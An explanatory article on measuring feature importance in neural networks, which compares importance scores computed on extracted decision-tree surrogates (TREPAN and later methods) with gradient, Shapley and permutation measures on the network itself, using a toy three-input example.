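# Measuring feature importance in neural networks: extracted decision trees compared with gradient and perturbation methods

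## What it means for a network to depend on an input

Feature importance is a measure of how much a predictive model relies on each of its inputs. A lender may want to know whether a credit model relies on an applicant's age, and a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model relies on the tissue in a scan or on marks left by the scanner. In a linear model, each input has a single coefficient, which largely shows how much the model relies on that input. A neural network has no such coefficient. Its weights, which may number in the billions, mix every input with the others over many layers, so measuring importance requires a further calculation.

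Researchers calculate feature importance in two main ways. They can work on the network directly, by computing its gradients or by changing its inputs and recording how the output changes. Or they can build a decision tree that imitates the network and calculate importance on the tree, where every step can be inspected. Whether the tree's importance scores also apply to the network depends partly on what it means to say that the network "relies on" an input, and that phrase has at least four common meanings.

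All of these methods treat a trained network as a function f. It takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), called features, and returns a number f(x), such as a predicted price or the score for one of several classes. Training has fixed the weights, so the same input always gives the same output. Anyone who can run the network can evaluate f at any input, including inputs that no data set contains.

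Local importance measures how much a feature affects one prediction, such as one applicant's score, while global importance measures its effect across a set of inputs, such as everyone who applied last year. The two can differ widely for the same network because a feature can decide a few predictions and hardly matter on average.

### Decision trees, surrogates and fidelity

A decision tree is a flowchart of threshold tests. Each test compares one feature with a threshold and sends the input left or right, until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction, which is why the *Decision Trees* chapter of the scikit-learn user guide describes a tree as a piecewise constant approximation.

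To choose a test, a tree-building algorithm needs a score for how mixed the labels at a node are. The usual score for classes is Gini impurity. If a share p_k of the examples at a node belongs to class k, the impurity is

$$H = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)$$

Gini impurity is the probability that two labels drawn at random from a node, with replacement, differ. It is 0 when all the labels are the same and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1/2 when they are evenly mixed. A split divides the node's examples between two child nodes. The reduction in impurity is the parent's impurity minus the average of the children's impurities, weighted by each child's share of the examples. When the labels are numbers instead of classes, variance replaces Gini impurity.

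A tree that imitates a network is a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that someone has trained to reproduce another model's outputs. Its training labels are the network's answers, not the true ones. Fidelity is the measure of how well the imitation has worked on a stated set of inputs. For classes it is usually the share of inputs on which surrogate and network agree. For numerical outputs, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses the share of the network's variance that a surrogate g reproduces:

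$$R^2(f, g) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A fidelity of 1 means that g imitates the network perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant equal to the network's average output. Fidelity depends on the set of inputs used to measure it. When Eshbaugh trained networks on California house prices, linear surrogates imitated them with a fidelity of about 0.65 in the middle of the income range but 0.29 in the lowest-income tenth.

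Fidelity also doesn't measure how well a surrogate predicts real outcomes. In Eshbaugh's test on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 to its network, but it explained only 67% of the variance in the actual costs, while the network explained 87%. A linear model that Eshbaugh trained directly on the costs explained 78%, more than the surrogate did.

### A network with three inputs

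A very small network is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has two hidden units, each of which applies the function relu(z), equal to z when z is positive and to 0 otherwise:

f(x1, x2, x3) = relu(2x1 + 2x2 − 0.5) − relu(2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5)

The data consist of the four pairs of x1 and x2 with values 0 or 1, all equally likely. A third feature, x3, always equals x1 + x2. The network receives x3 but multiplies it by a weight of zero, so x3 does not appear on the right-hand side.

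| x1 | x2 | x3 | relu(2x1 + 2x2 − 0.5) | relu(2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5) | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

On the data, then, f equals "x1 or x2". Suppose the true labels follow the same rule, so the network makes no mistakes. Away from the data, f is a ramp that stays at 0 until x1 + x2 reaches 0.25, rises to 1 at 0.75, and stays there.

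Changing x3 alone never changes the output. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, formalize this condition as the global functional null, which a feature satisfies if some function of the remaining features equals f at every possible input. Here x3 satisfies this condition, but x1 and x2 do not. On the data, however, f is 1 exactly when x3 is above 0.5, so x3 alone is enough to predict every output there, even though the network does not use it.

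### Four meanings of dependence

The **slope at a point** is the partial derivative of f in a feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others are held fixed. It is zero for every feature at all four data points. At (0, 0, 0) both hidden units are off. At the other three points both are on, and their slopes of 2 and −2 cancel. The ramp, where the slope is 2 in both x1 and x2, lies entirely between the data points.

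The same thing happens in real networks. Raskutti and colleagues computed the slope with respect to every pixel for a network that classifies handwritten digits, using ten images of a zero. When the network was right and very confident, the slopes were close to zero because its output had levelled off. Those predictions still depended on the pixels. A slope of zero means that a tiny change makes no difference, but a large change might.

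**Contribution relative to a baseline.** A feature's contribution is its share of the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a chosen reference input called the baseline. For the input (1, 1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), the difference is 1. Resetting only x1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, as does resetting only x2. Resetting one feature at a time therefore assigns no contribution to either, although together they account for the whole difference. The Shapley value, defined below, assigns 1/2 to each of x1 and x2.

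The attributions depend on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common options: all zeros, the average input, a random draw from the training data, or a baseline suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of an image. With (1, 0, 1) as the baseline, f(x) − f(x′) is 0 for the same input, and x1 and x2 both receive an attribution of 0.

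**Share of output variance.** This meaning is global and needs no labels. Over the four data points, the variance of f is 3/16. The output averages 1/2 when x1 is 0 and 1 when x1 is 1. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, so x1 alone accounts for a third of the total. The same is true of x2. The remaining third comes from their interaction, since x1 makes a difference only when x2 is 0. These shares of variance, for main effects and interactions, are called Sobol indices. The share of x3 is zero if x3 varies independently of the other two. If x3 keeps its link to them, knowing x3 removes all the variance in the output, so its share is 100%.

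**Loss of accuracy without the feature.** The last meaning brings in the true labels. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

$$FI_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$$

where L is the error, Y the true label, X̃_j a scrambled version of feature j, and X_−j the other features, left as they are. To scramble x1 in the running example, replace it with a random draw from its own values. The output goes wrong only if x2 is 0 and the draw differs from the original value, which happens a quarter of the time. The error therefore rises from 0 to 1/4 for x1, by the same amount for x2, and not at all for x3.

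*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) uses the ratio of the two errors instead of their difference. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance on the input. The ratio is undefined for the running example because the original error is zero.

Another way to remove a feature is to train a new model without it. A network trained without x1 could use x3 instead and lose no accuracy, and one trained without x3 could use x1 and x2. Retraining therefore assigns zero importance to all three features. It measures whether a feature is necessary for the task, but reveals little about which features the existing network uses.

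Raskutti and colleagues found the same difference in simulated data where the outcome depended on the averages of pairs of nearly identical features. Scrambling gave high importance to both features in each pair, while retraining without one feature at a time gave little importance to either, because the retrained model could use the other one.

### The Shapley value

Measures that remove a single feature, or look at a single feature by itself, miss the joint effects of features. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) makes this criticism and recommends considering all subsets of features. The standard tool for this is the Shapley value from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its players.

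The players here are the features. A coalition S is a set of features treated as present, and a value function v(S) gives the model's output when only those are present. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature j is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the contribution of feature j when it is added to the set S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. The Shapley value is therefore the average contribution of j over all orderings.

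The three features can be added in six orders. For the earlier input (1, 1, 2), with absent features set to 0, adding x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 in the three orders where x1 comes before x2. In the other three, x2 has already raised the output to 1, so x1 adds nothing. The Shapley value φ1 is therefore 1/2, and by symmetry φ2 is also 1/2. Adding x3 never changes the output, so φ3 is 0. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the output with every feature present and the output with none. The number of coalitions doubles with each extra feature, so for larger networks researchers estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

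The formula does not specify what "absent" means. Absent features can be set to a fixed baseline. The interventional value function instead fills them in with random draws from the data, ignoring any link to the features that are present. The conditional (or observational) value function draws them only from cases that match the present features. For the input (1, 1, 2), both versions distribute 1/4, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 3/4. The interventional version gives 1/8 to x1, 1/8 to x2 and 0 to x3, which the network does not use. In the conditional version, any one of the three features is enough to establish that the output is 1, so the first feature added receives the whole 1/4. Averaged over all orders, each feature receives 1/12, so x3 gets as much as x1 or x2.

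In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced this effect with health records. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional Shapley value for body mass index was zero, but the conditional one was not, because body mass index correlates with features the model used.

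They do not treat this as a flaw. In one test, they ranked features by their contribution to loan applicants' predicted risk of default, then reset the features to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In another test, they simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. They conclude that interventional values suit questions about a particular model, while conditional values suit questions about the world. Importance computed on an extracted tree is meant to describe a particular network, so for that purpose the 1/12 for x3 is an error.

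### What the network uses and what the data contain

All four meanings differ from the association between a feature and the true label, which is a property of the data alone. In the running example, the correlation with the label is 0.58 for x1, 0.58 for x2 and 0.82 for x3, even though x3 has weight zero.

Statisticians also ask whether a feature is conditionally associated with the label, meaning that it adds information about the label once the other features are known. Here no feature does, because any two of the three determine the third. Neither standard identifies x3 as the feature the network doesn't use, since all three features are relevant by the unconditional standard and none is by the conditional one.

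| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, at every data point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value at (1, 1, 2), baseline (0, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of output variance, main effect | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rise in error after scrambling | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Rise in error after retraining without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the true label | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

A model can also depend on a feature that is useless for prediction. Ewald and colleagues simulated data in which two nearly identical features, a and b, had nothing to do with the outcome. The linear model they trained still contained the term 0.36a − 0.36b. On ordinary data the two parts of the term cancel and do no harm. When they scrambled a, the parts no longer cancelled and the error rose, which showed that the model depended on a.

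Several papers distinguish a feature's importance to the model from its importance in the data. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) classifies importance scores by whether they describe the model or the data, and by whether they are local or global. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R software package, cautions that measures based on a model's error show how much its predictions rely on features when those features are disturbed in a particular way, and are not general measures of statistical dependence.

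Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a function does not use a feature if and only if that feature adds no information about the outcome given the others. The two most important conditions are that the function reproduces the outcome exactly and that the other features do not determine the one in question. The running example meets the first condition but not the second. Real data sets with overlapping measurements often come close to failing the second as well.

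### A difference of model or a difference of measure

A typical study of extracted trees ranks the features in the tree by impurity importance, the total reduction in impurity from all the splits on a feature. It then ranks the features in the network by a different measure, such as Shapley values or slopes, and compares the two rankings. This comparison changes both the model and the measure, so if the rankings disagree, the tree may be a poor stand-in for the network, or the two measures may capture different properties. Any work on the subject has to distinguish these two explanations, and two small trees illustrate both.

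A tree with a single test, which predicts 1 if x3 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, matches the network on all four data points, so its fidelity on those points is perfect. An algorithm would also most naturally find this tree. With three labels of 1 and one label of 0, the impurity at the top node is 3/8. A split on x3 removes all of it, while a split on x1 or x2 reduces it by only 1/8.

The same measure, the rise in error after scrambling an input, can be applied to both models. For x1, x2 and x3, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 0 in the network, and 0, 0 and 3/8 in the tree. Since the measure is the same, the whole discrepancy comes from the extraction. The tree agrees with the network on the data but is a different function. The two differ at hybrid inputs, which combine values from different data points. At (1, 1, 0), for example, the network returns 1 and the tree returns 0.

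The other tree tests x1 first. If x1 is above 0.5, it predicts 1; otherwise it tests x2, and predicts 1 if x2 is above 0.5 and 0 if not. Its fidelity on the data is also perfect, and scrambling gives 1/4, 1/4 and 0, the same as for the network. But the tree's impurity importance is 1/8 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. (The test of x2 applies to half the data and reduces the impurity there from 1/2 to 0.) This makes x2 twice as important as x1, although the two are interchangeable in the function the tree imitates. If the tree had tested x2 first, the two values would be swapped. The mismatch with the network's Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 comes entirely from the impurity measure, though it could be mistaken for a failure of the tree.

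Both kinds of difference are common outside toy examples. Fisher and colleagues based their method on the fact that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on daily bicycle rentals. They ranked its features by scrambling each one and by retraining without each one, and the two measures gave different orders.

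Sarpong and Commey cite a larger comparison by Krishna and colleagues, covering six attribution methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If a study finds a rank correlation of 0.5 between impurity importance on a tree and Shapley values on a network, that is little evidence against the tree, because two methods applied to the same network often agree no better. High agreement would not show that the tree matches the network either, because an error from the extraction and a difference between the measures can offset each other.

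Raskutti and colleagues advise against benchmarking methods on one another unless they are known to target the same notion of relevance. Isolating the error due to extraction therefore means applying the same measure to the network and the extracted tree, with the same inputs and baseline. This rules out impurity importance, because a network has no splits, and gradients, because a tree's output is flat except at its thresholds, so its slopes are zero or undefined. That leaves measures that only require running a model on chosen inputs: scrambling, variance shares, and Shapley values with a stated value function.

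## Extracting a tree by querying the network

A network can label any input, so a tree that imitates it can be trained on more than the original data set. The usual method is to choose inputs, run the network on them, and fit a tree to the resulting labels. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, call such methods pedagogical. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box, whereas decompositional methods use its weights. Their review covers 89 papers, and the earliest method dates from 1988.

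Queries are inputs that an algorithm makes up for this purpose, and it draws them from the query distribution. This distribution partly determines which features end up in the tree. In the three-input example, it determines whether the tree splits on features that the network uses or on x3, which the network ignores.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that researchers still use as a benchmark. TREPAN first runs the network on every training example and replaces the true label with the network's output. All later labels also come from the network. The algorithm needs no information about the network's architecture or training, so it also works on other opaque models.

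An ordinary tree-building algorithm has fewer examples for each split as the tree grows, because every split divides them between two children. Splits near the bottom may be based on only a handful of examples. TREPAN makes up the shortfall by querying the network. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs at a node before the algorithm chose a split, so if 40 training examples reached a node, it generated 960 queries. Each query has to satisfy all the tests on the path from the root to that node.

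To make the queries resemble real inputs, TREPAN models the distribution of each feature separately. For a feature with a few possible values, it counts how often each value occurs in the training data. For a continuous feature, it places a small bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves, which is called kernel density estimation. It then creates a query by drawing a value for each feature independently from that feature's distribution.

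In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, the doctoral thesis that describes the algorithm in full, Craven (1996) calls this a significant limitation because the model ignores dependencies among features. The thesis adds a partial remedy, in which TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at each new node from the training examples that reach it, and uses the new estimates if they differ significantly from those higher up the tree. In the running example, no data row with x1 = 0 has x3 = 2, so with enough data the re-estimated distributions at the node for x1 = 0 would no longer produce that value. But x2 and x3 would still vary independently within the node, even though they are equal there in the data.

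TREPAN's splits can involve several features at once. An m-of-n test lists n conditions and is true if at least m of them hold. For example, 2-of-{a, b, c} is true if at least two of a, b and c are true. The algorithm first finds the best single-feature test. In the thesis, it scores tests by information gain, the reduction in entropy, which measures how mixed the labels are, as Gini impurity does. It then tries adding one condition at a time, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one. It keeps an addition only if the gain improves and the new test divides the inputs in a significantly different way.

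Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the largest potential improvement in fidelity, which it estimates as

$$\text{reach}(N) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(N))$$

Here reach(N) is the share of inputs that arrive at node N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.05, so the algorithm expands it before a node that 40% reach with a fidelity of 0.9, which scores 0.04. A user can therefore stop at any size and still have a tree that covers the most important disagreements.

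A node becomes a leaf once TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it have the same label. If every input so far has had the same label, the number of inputs required is

$$m_L = \frac{z^2(1 - \varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the tolerated share of other labels and z depends on the tolerated risk of a mistake. Craven and Shavlik set both at 5%, which makes z about 1.645 and m_L about 52. Growth also stops at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in their paper and 31 in the thesis. The thesis version then compares all the intermediate trees on held-out examples and returns the one with the highest fidelity.

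### Fidelity and accuracy on real data

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene), recognizing protein-coding regions in DNA, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the true labels with C4.5, a standard algorithm. All percentages refer to held-out examples.

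| Data set | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. They were also small, averaging 10 internal nodes on the protein-coding data compared with 155 for C4.5, although an m-of-n test takes longer to read than a test of one feature. The extracted trees still disagreed with their networks on 4% to 14% of real examples.

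Craven's thesis raised the minimum to 10,000 inputs per node and added two tasks, finding faults in telephone lines and predicting the stresses in English words. Fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8% across the six tasks. The thesis also extracted a tree from a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-story building. The tree had only four internal nodes and chose the same action as the network about 90% of the time. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network's ratings for stopping and continuing were almost equal, so by the network's own estimates they made little difference. A fidelity percentage counts these disagreements the same as those about confident predictions.

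### How the query distribution changes the tree

An algorithm that uses only the four data rows of the running example returns the single split on x3 described earlier, because that split removes all the impurity.

Now suppose an algorithm draws each feature independently, as TREPAN does for its queries. Then x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, while x3 is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Many of these queries combine values that never occur together in the data, such as (1, 1, 0). The network outputs 1 for three quarters of the queries at every value of x3, so a split on x3 gives no information about the output.

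| Split at the root | Impurity removed, data rows | Impurity removed, independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| x3 | 0.375 | 0 |

The splits on x1 and x2 are tied. If the algorithm breaks the tie in favor of x1, it grows the other tree from the earlier comparison, which tests x1 and then x2. This tree matches the network on every combination of values in the queries. The tree that splits on x3 would match the network on only 62.5% of those queries.

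(TREPAN itself would go one step further. After choosing x1 it would try adding x2, and arrive at the test 1-of-{x1, x2}. This reproduces the network in a single node and treats the two features alike.)

TREPAN uses both training examples and queries, so the extracted tree can depend on the proportion of each. If a share w of the inputs at the root are training examples and the rest are independent queries, a split on x3 removes 0.375w² of impurity and a split on x1 removes 0.125, so x3 scores higher when w is above about 0.58. With 10,000 inputs at the root and single-feature tests, a tree would split on x3 if 6,000 of the inputs were training examples, and on x1 or x2 if 5,000 were. A larger data set can therefore make the tree a worse guide to what the network uses. In Craven's protein-coding experiments, the training sets alone exceeded 10,000 examples, so TREPAN chose the root split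 without any queries.

The thesis also reports how fidelity changed on the same six tasks when the queries were removed or altered. Without queries, fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, word stresses and promoters, but differed little for protein coding and voting. Queries drawn uniformly from the whole input space gave considerably worse trees on three tasks, because the algorithm used its splits on regions with hardly any real data. Re-estimating the distributions at each node made almost no difference on any task.

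On the telephone data, by contrast, the trees had considerably higher fidelity without queries. Craven attributes this to the many known dependencies among the features in that data set. The model, which treated features as independent, could not represent these dependencies and so generated "misleading samples".

Those samples were misleading about real telephone faults, and the test measured fidelity on real cases. Unrealistic samples have an advantage for finding out which features a network uses. Only inputs in which x3 differs from x1 + x2 can show that the network ignores x3, and the data contain none. Queries close to the data help a tree imitate the network where it normally operates, while queries that break the links between features help distinguish the features the network uses from their correlates. When the features are strongly dependent, an algorithm with a limited number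 of splits may not be able to do both well.

### Splits based on the network's sensitivity

Another way to keep unused features out of the tree is to change the rule for choosing splits. *ANN-DT* (Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws, 1999) chooses the feature and the threshold by separate criteria. According to *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li et al., 2022), it analyzes how the network's responses vary across a set of sampled points and calculates each feature's significance from correlations between variations. It then splits on the most significant feature, at the threshold that minimizes the weighted variance of the outputs in the two branches. DecText (Boz, 2002) also chooses splits partly by the network's sensitivity to each feature.

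Whether such a rule excludes x3 depends on how it measures sensitivity. A simple version takes random pairs of points and correlates the distance between their values of a feature with the distance between the network's outputs. For pairs of data rows, the correlation is 0.26 for both x1 and x2 and 0.68 for x3, so the tree would still split on x3. For pairs of independent queries, the correlation is still 0.26 for x1 and x2 but falls to 0 for x3. This version therefore has the same weakness as Gini impurity if the sampled points preserve the link between the features. A rule that changes one feature while holding the others fixed would give x3 a sensitivity of zero even at the data rows, because it creates its own hybrid inputs.

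### Sampling from a fitted distribution

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) replaced TREPAN's separate model of each feature with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data. Each Gaussian describes a cluster of points in which the features vary independently, but several Gaussians together can represent a dependency between features. For example, if one cluster has high values of both height and weight and another has low values of both, height and weight are correlated in the mixture.

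The algorithm then grows an ordinary tree with single-feature tests. At each node it samples n new queries from the part of the mixture that satisfies the tests on the path, labels them with the model, and chooses the split that most reduces Gini impurity. It can sample directly from this restricted distribution because standard methods can sample from an axis-aligned Gaussian cut off at a threshold. An older algorithm, born-again trees, draws inputs from the full distribution and discards those that do not reach the node. It would need about a million draws to get 1,000 queries at a node that one input in 1,000 reaches.

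In the running example, the number of mixture components determines whether the tree splits on x3. With a single component, the three features are independent, so a split on x3 removes no impurity. With four narrow components, one on each data row, almost every query has x3 close to x1 + x2, and the tree splits on x3. A mixture that fits the data more closely is more likely to produce a tree that uses the wrong feature.

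Continuous queries also reveal parts of the network's behavior that the four data rows do not. The output crosses 0.5 along the diagonal line x1 + x2 = 0.5, which a tree with single-feature tests can only approximate by a staircase of many small splits. Li et al. make the same criticism of such trees in general, arguing that the trees can need an intractably large number of rules because a network's class boundaries seldom run parallel to the axes.

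Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees from CART, another standard algorithm, on a range of data sets. For three classification tasks with neural networks, they measured fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Data set | Fidelity, Bastani and colleagues | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 0.997 | 0.964 |
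| Prostate cancer | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The new algorithm also did better on every other task in the comparison, though only modestly for these three networks. A companion paper, *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), argues that choosing the best split at each step suits interpretation because more relevant features appear higher in the tree. That is true if "relevant" means useful for predicting the network's output under the query distribution. In the running example, x3 is the most relevant feature by that standard whenever the queries stay close to the data.

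### Growing the tree for a different objective

The algorithms so far mostly aim for high fidelity. CORTEX, which Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, designed for data in which some classes are rare, changes the objective by giving each kind of error a cost. By default, the cost of mistaking class i for class j is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{N_i + N_j}{N_i}$$

where N_i and N_j are the numbers of examples in the two classes. With 900 examples of a common class and 100 of a rare one, mislabeling a rare example costs 10 and mislabeling a common one costs about 1.1. Each leaf predicts the class with the lowest total cost. A leaf with 80 common examples and 20 rare ones therefore predicts the rare class, since the errors would cost about 89 instead of 200.

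Kopanja and colleagues trained networks on eight public data sets and fitted CORTEX trees to held-out examples labeled by the networks. They do not describe generating queries. In the running example, costs of this kind would not keep x3 out of the tree. Before any split, the best prediction for the four data rows has a cost of 4. Splitting on x3 reduces the cost to 0, while splitting on x1 reduces it only to 4/3.

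For networks with two hidden layers, CORTEX's average fidelity ranged from 0.84 to 0.999 across the data sets, and TREPAN's from 0.41 to 0.99. These figures probably overstate how well the CORTEX trees imitate the networks on new inputs. An ordinary decision tree in the same comparison had a fidelity of exactly 1 on every data set, which suggests that Kopanja and colleagues measured fidelity on the examples they used to fit the trees.

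The size comparison between CORTEX and TREPAN is also doubtful. CORTEX produced between 10 and 53 rules on average. TREPAN's reported averages are all between 1,505 and 1,530, with a standard deviation of 885 on each data set, even though the eight data sets are very different. Failing to reset a counter between the 100 runs would produce numbers like these. The comparison with the ordinary tree, which had between 16 and 175 rules, is better evidence that CORTEX gives smaller trees.

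*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the objective can matter. It aims to explain why a model's average prediction changes when the population changes, for example when a bank starts to receive applications from a different group of people. The method uses a tree to divide the population into subgroups, then attributes the change in the average prediction to changes in the share of people who take each branch. Some of the change may remain unexplained, because the model's average output within a leaf can differ between the old population P and the new population Q.

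For neural networks the method needs a surrogate tree. Bewley and colleagues first grew one in the standard way, by reducing the Gini impurity of the network's predictions, and found that it often left too much of the change unexplained to be usable. They then replaced the impurity of a leaf l with

$$I(l) = \left(\frac{|P_l|}{|P|} + \frac{|Q_l|}{|Q|}\right) \times \left|\bar{f}_P(l) - \bar{f}_Q(l)\right|$$

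The bracket adds the shares of the two populations that fall in the leaf, and the last factor is the difference between the network's average outputs for the two populations within that leaf. Minimizing this quantity favors subgroups in which the network's average output is similar for both populations.

They tested both objectives on a network that predicts diabetes, using people at low and high risk from their family history as the two populations. With ten leaves, the standard tree left 73% of the change unexplained and the new one left 8.1%. The improvement was moderate on a data set about home equity loans. In a larger test on 250 population changes in US census data, trees grown with the new objective left less than 6% unexplained on average, and standard trees did substantially worse.

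The aim here was to explain population changes, so the percentages don't directly measure feature importance. They do show that a tree grown to separate a network's labels can work poorly for another task. Gini impurity, the costs in CORTEX and the objective in SHAPSHIFT all lack a term for whether the network uses a feature. With any of them, a feature can enter the tree because it is correlated with one that the network does use.

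### How many queries make the tree reproducible

Because the queries are random, two extractions from the same network can produce different trees. A small difference near the root can change everything below it. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same random forest, a model of diabetes risk with 384 features, and compared each pair node by node. With 2,000 queries per node, 52% of the corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 20,000 queries, 67% did. For born-again trees, the figures were 22% and 25%.

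They also prove that their tree converges to a fixed tree as the number of queries grows, assuming no two splits are exactly tied. They consider such ties very unlikely in practice, but the running example has one, because x1 and x2 are interchangeable in the network and have the same distribution. Chance or an arbitrary rule therefore decides which of the two comes first in the tree, however many independent queries an algorithm uses.

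Near-ties between candidate splits are a more common problem. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) worked out how many queries an algorithm needs to choose the same split again with high probability. Their algorithm generates queries by adding a little random noise to real data rows. At each node, it compares the best split with the other candidates and estimates the probability that a new sample would rank each of them higher. If these probabilities add up to too high a total, it draws more queries and repeats the comparison.

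For two candidate splits, the number of queries required is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 z^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the difference between the impurities that the two splits leave, σ² measures how much the estimate of that difference varies from sample to sample, and z depends on the tolerated risk of a different choice. The factor of 2 is there because both the original sample and the repeat are subject to chance. Halving the difference between the splits quadruples the number of queries.

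Suppose the queries in the running example are independent and x2 equals 1 in 51% of them instead of 50%. A split on x2 then removes 0.0049 more impurity than a split on x1. With a tolerated risk of 10%, the formula gives about 17,000 queries for this one decision. If x2 equals 1 in 50.1% of the queries, the number rises to about 1.6 million.

Zhou and colleagues found similar numbers in simulations. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points with five features, then extracted a five-layer tree from it 100 times, limiting the number of queries at each node. With limits of 10,000 and 100,000, the 100 trees had several different structures. All 100 had the same structure only when the limit was 1,000,000. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new inputs on average, and raising the limit did not significantly improve this agreement. High fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that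 a second extraction would produce the same tree.

Extracting the same tree each time was no easier with real data. Zhou and colleagues also used 836 responses to an 88-question survey about depression, and allowed up to 500,000 queries per split. The most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions. It uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the full model about 90% of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the trees varied because the survey offers so many possible splits that the best ones are nearly indistinguishable.

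The teacher in these experiments was a random forest, so the numbers for a neural network could be higher or lower. The test for choosing a split still applies to a neural network because it uses only the model's outputs. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends the idea from trees to other kinds of surrogate. It concludes that when the candidate surrogates are very complex, telling them apart can take so many queries that extraction becomes computationally infeasible.

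Zhou and colleagues point out that instability matters more for some uses of the tree than for others. A tree that replaces the original model correctly describes how the new system makes its predictions, even if chance determined its structure. But a tree meant to explain the original model needs a reproducible structure, because otherwise a reader may be interpreting an accident of sampling. Importance scores computed on the tree are meant to explain the original model, so they also need that structure to be reproducible.

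A reproducible tree can still misrepresent the network. In the running example, when the queries stay close to the data rows, as they do with the noise method of Zhou and colleagues, a split on x3 removes about 0.25 more impurity than a split on x1. With that difference, nearly every repeated extraction chooses x3 after a few dozen queries.

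## Computing feature importance on the extracted tree

A formula computes importance scores from the extracted tree, and it can introduce errors no matter how well the tree imitates the network. The two trees from the running example help separate these errors from errors in the tree. One tree tests only x3, and the other tests x1 and then x2. Both match the network on all four data rows.

### Impurity importance

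The most common formula adds up the reductions in impurity from all the splits on a feature:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(j) = \sum_{t \text{ splits on } j} p_t \, \Delta_t$$

Here p_t is the share of examples that reach node t, and Δ_t is the reduction in impurity from the split at that node. A feature's score is the sum of p_t × Δ_t over the internal nodes that test that feature. Software often divides every score by the total, so that the scores sum to 1. For a random forest, the score is the average over the trees.

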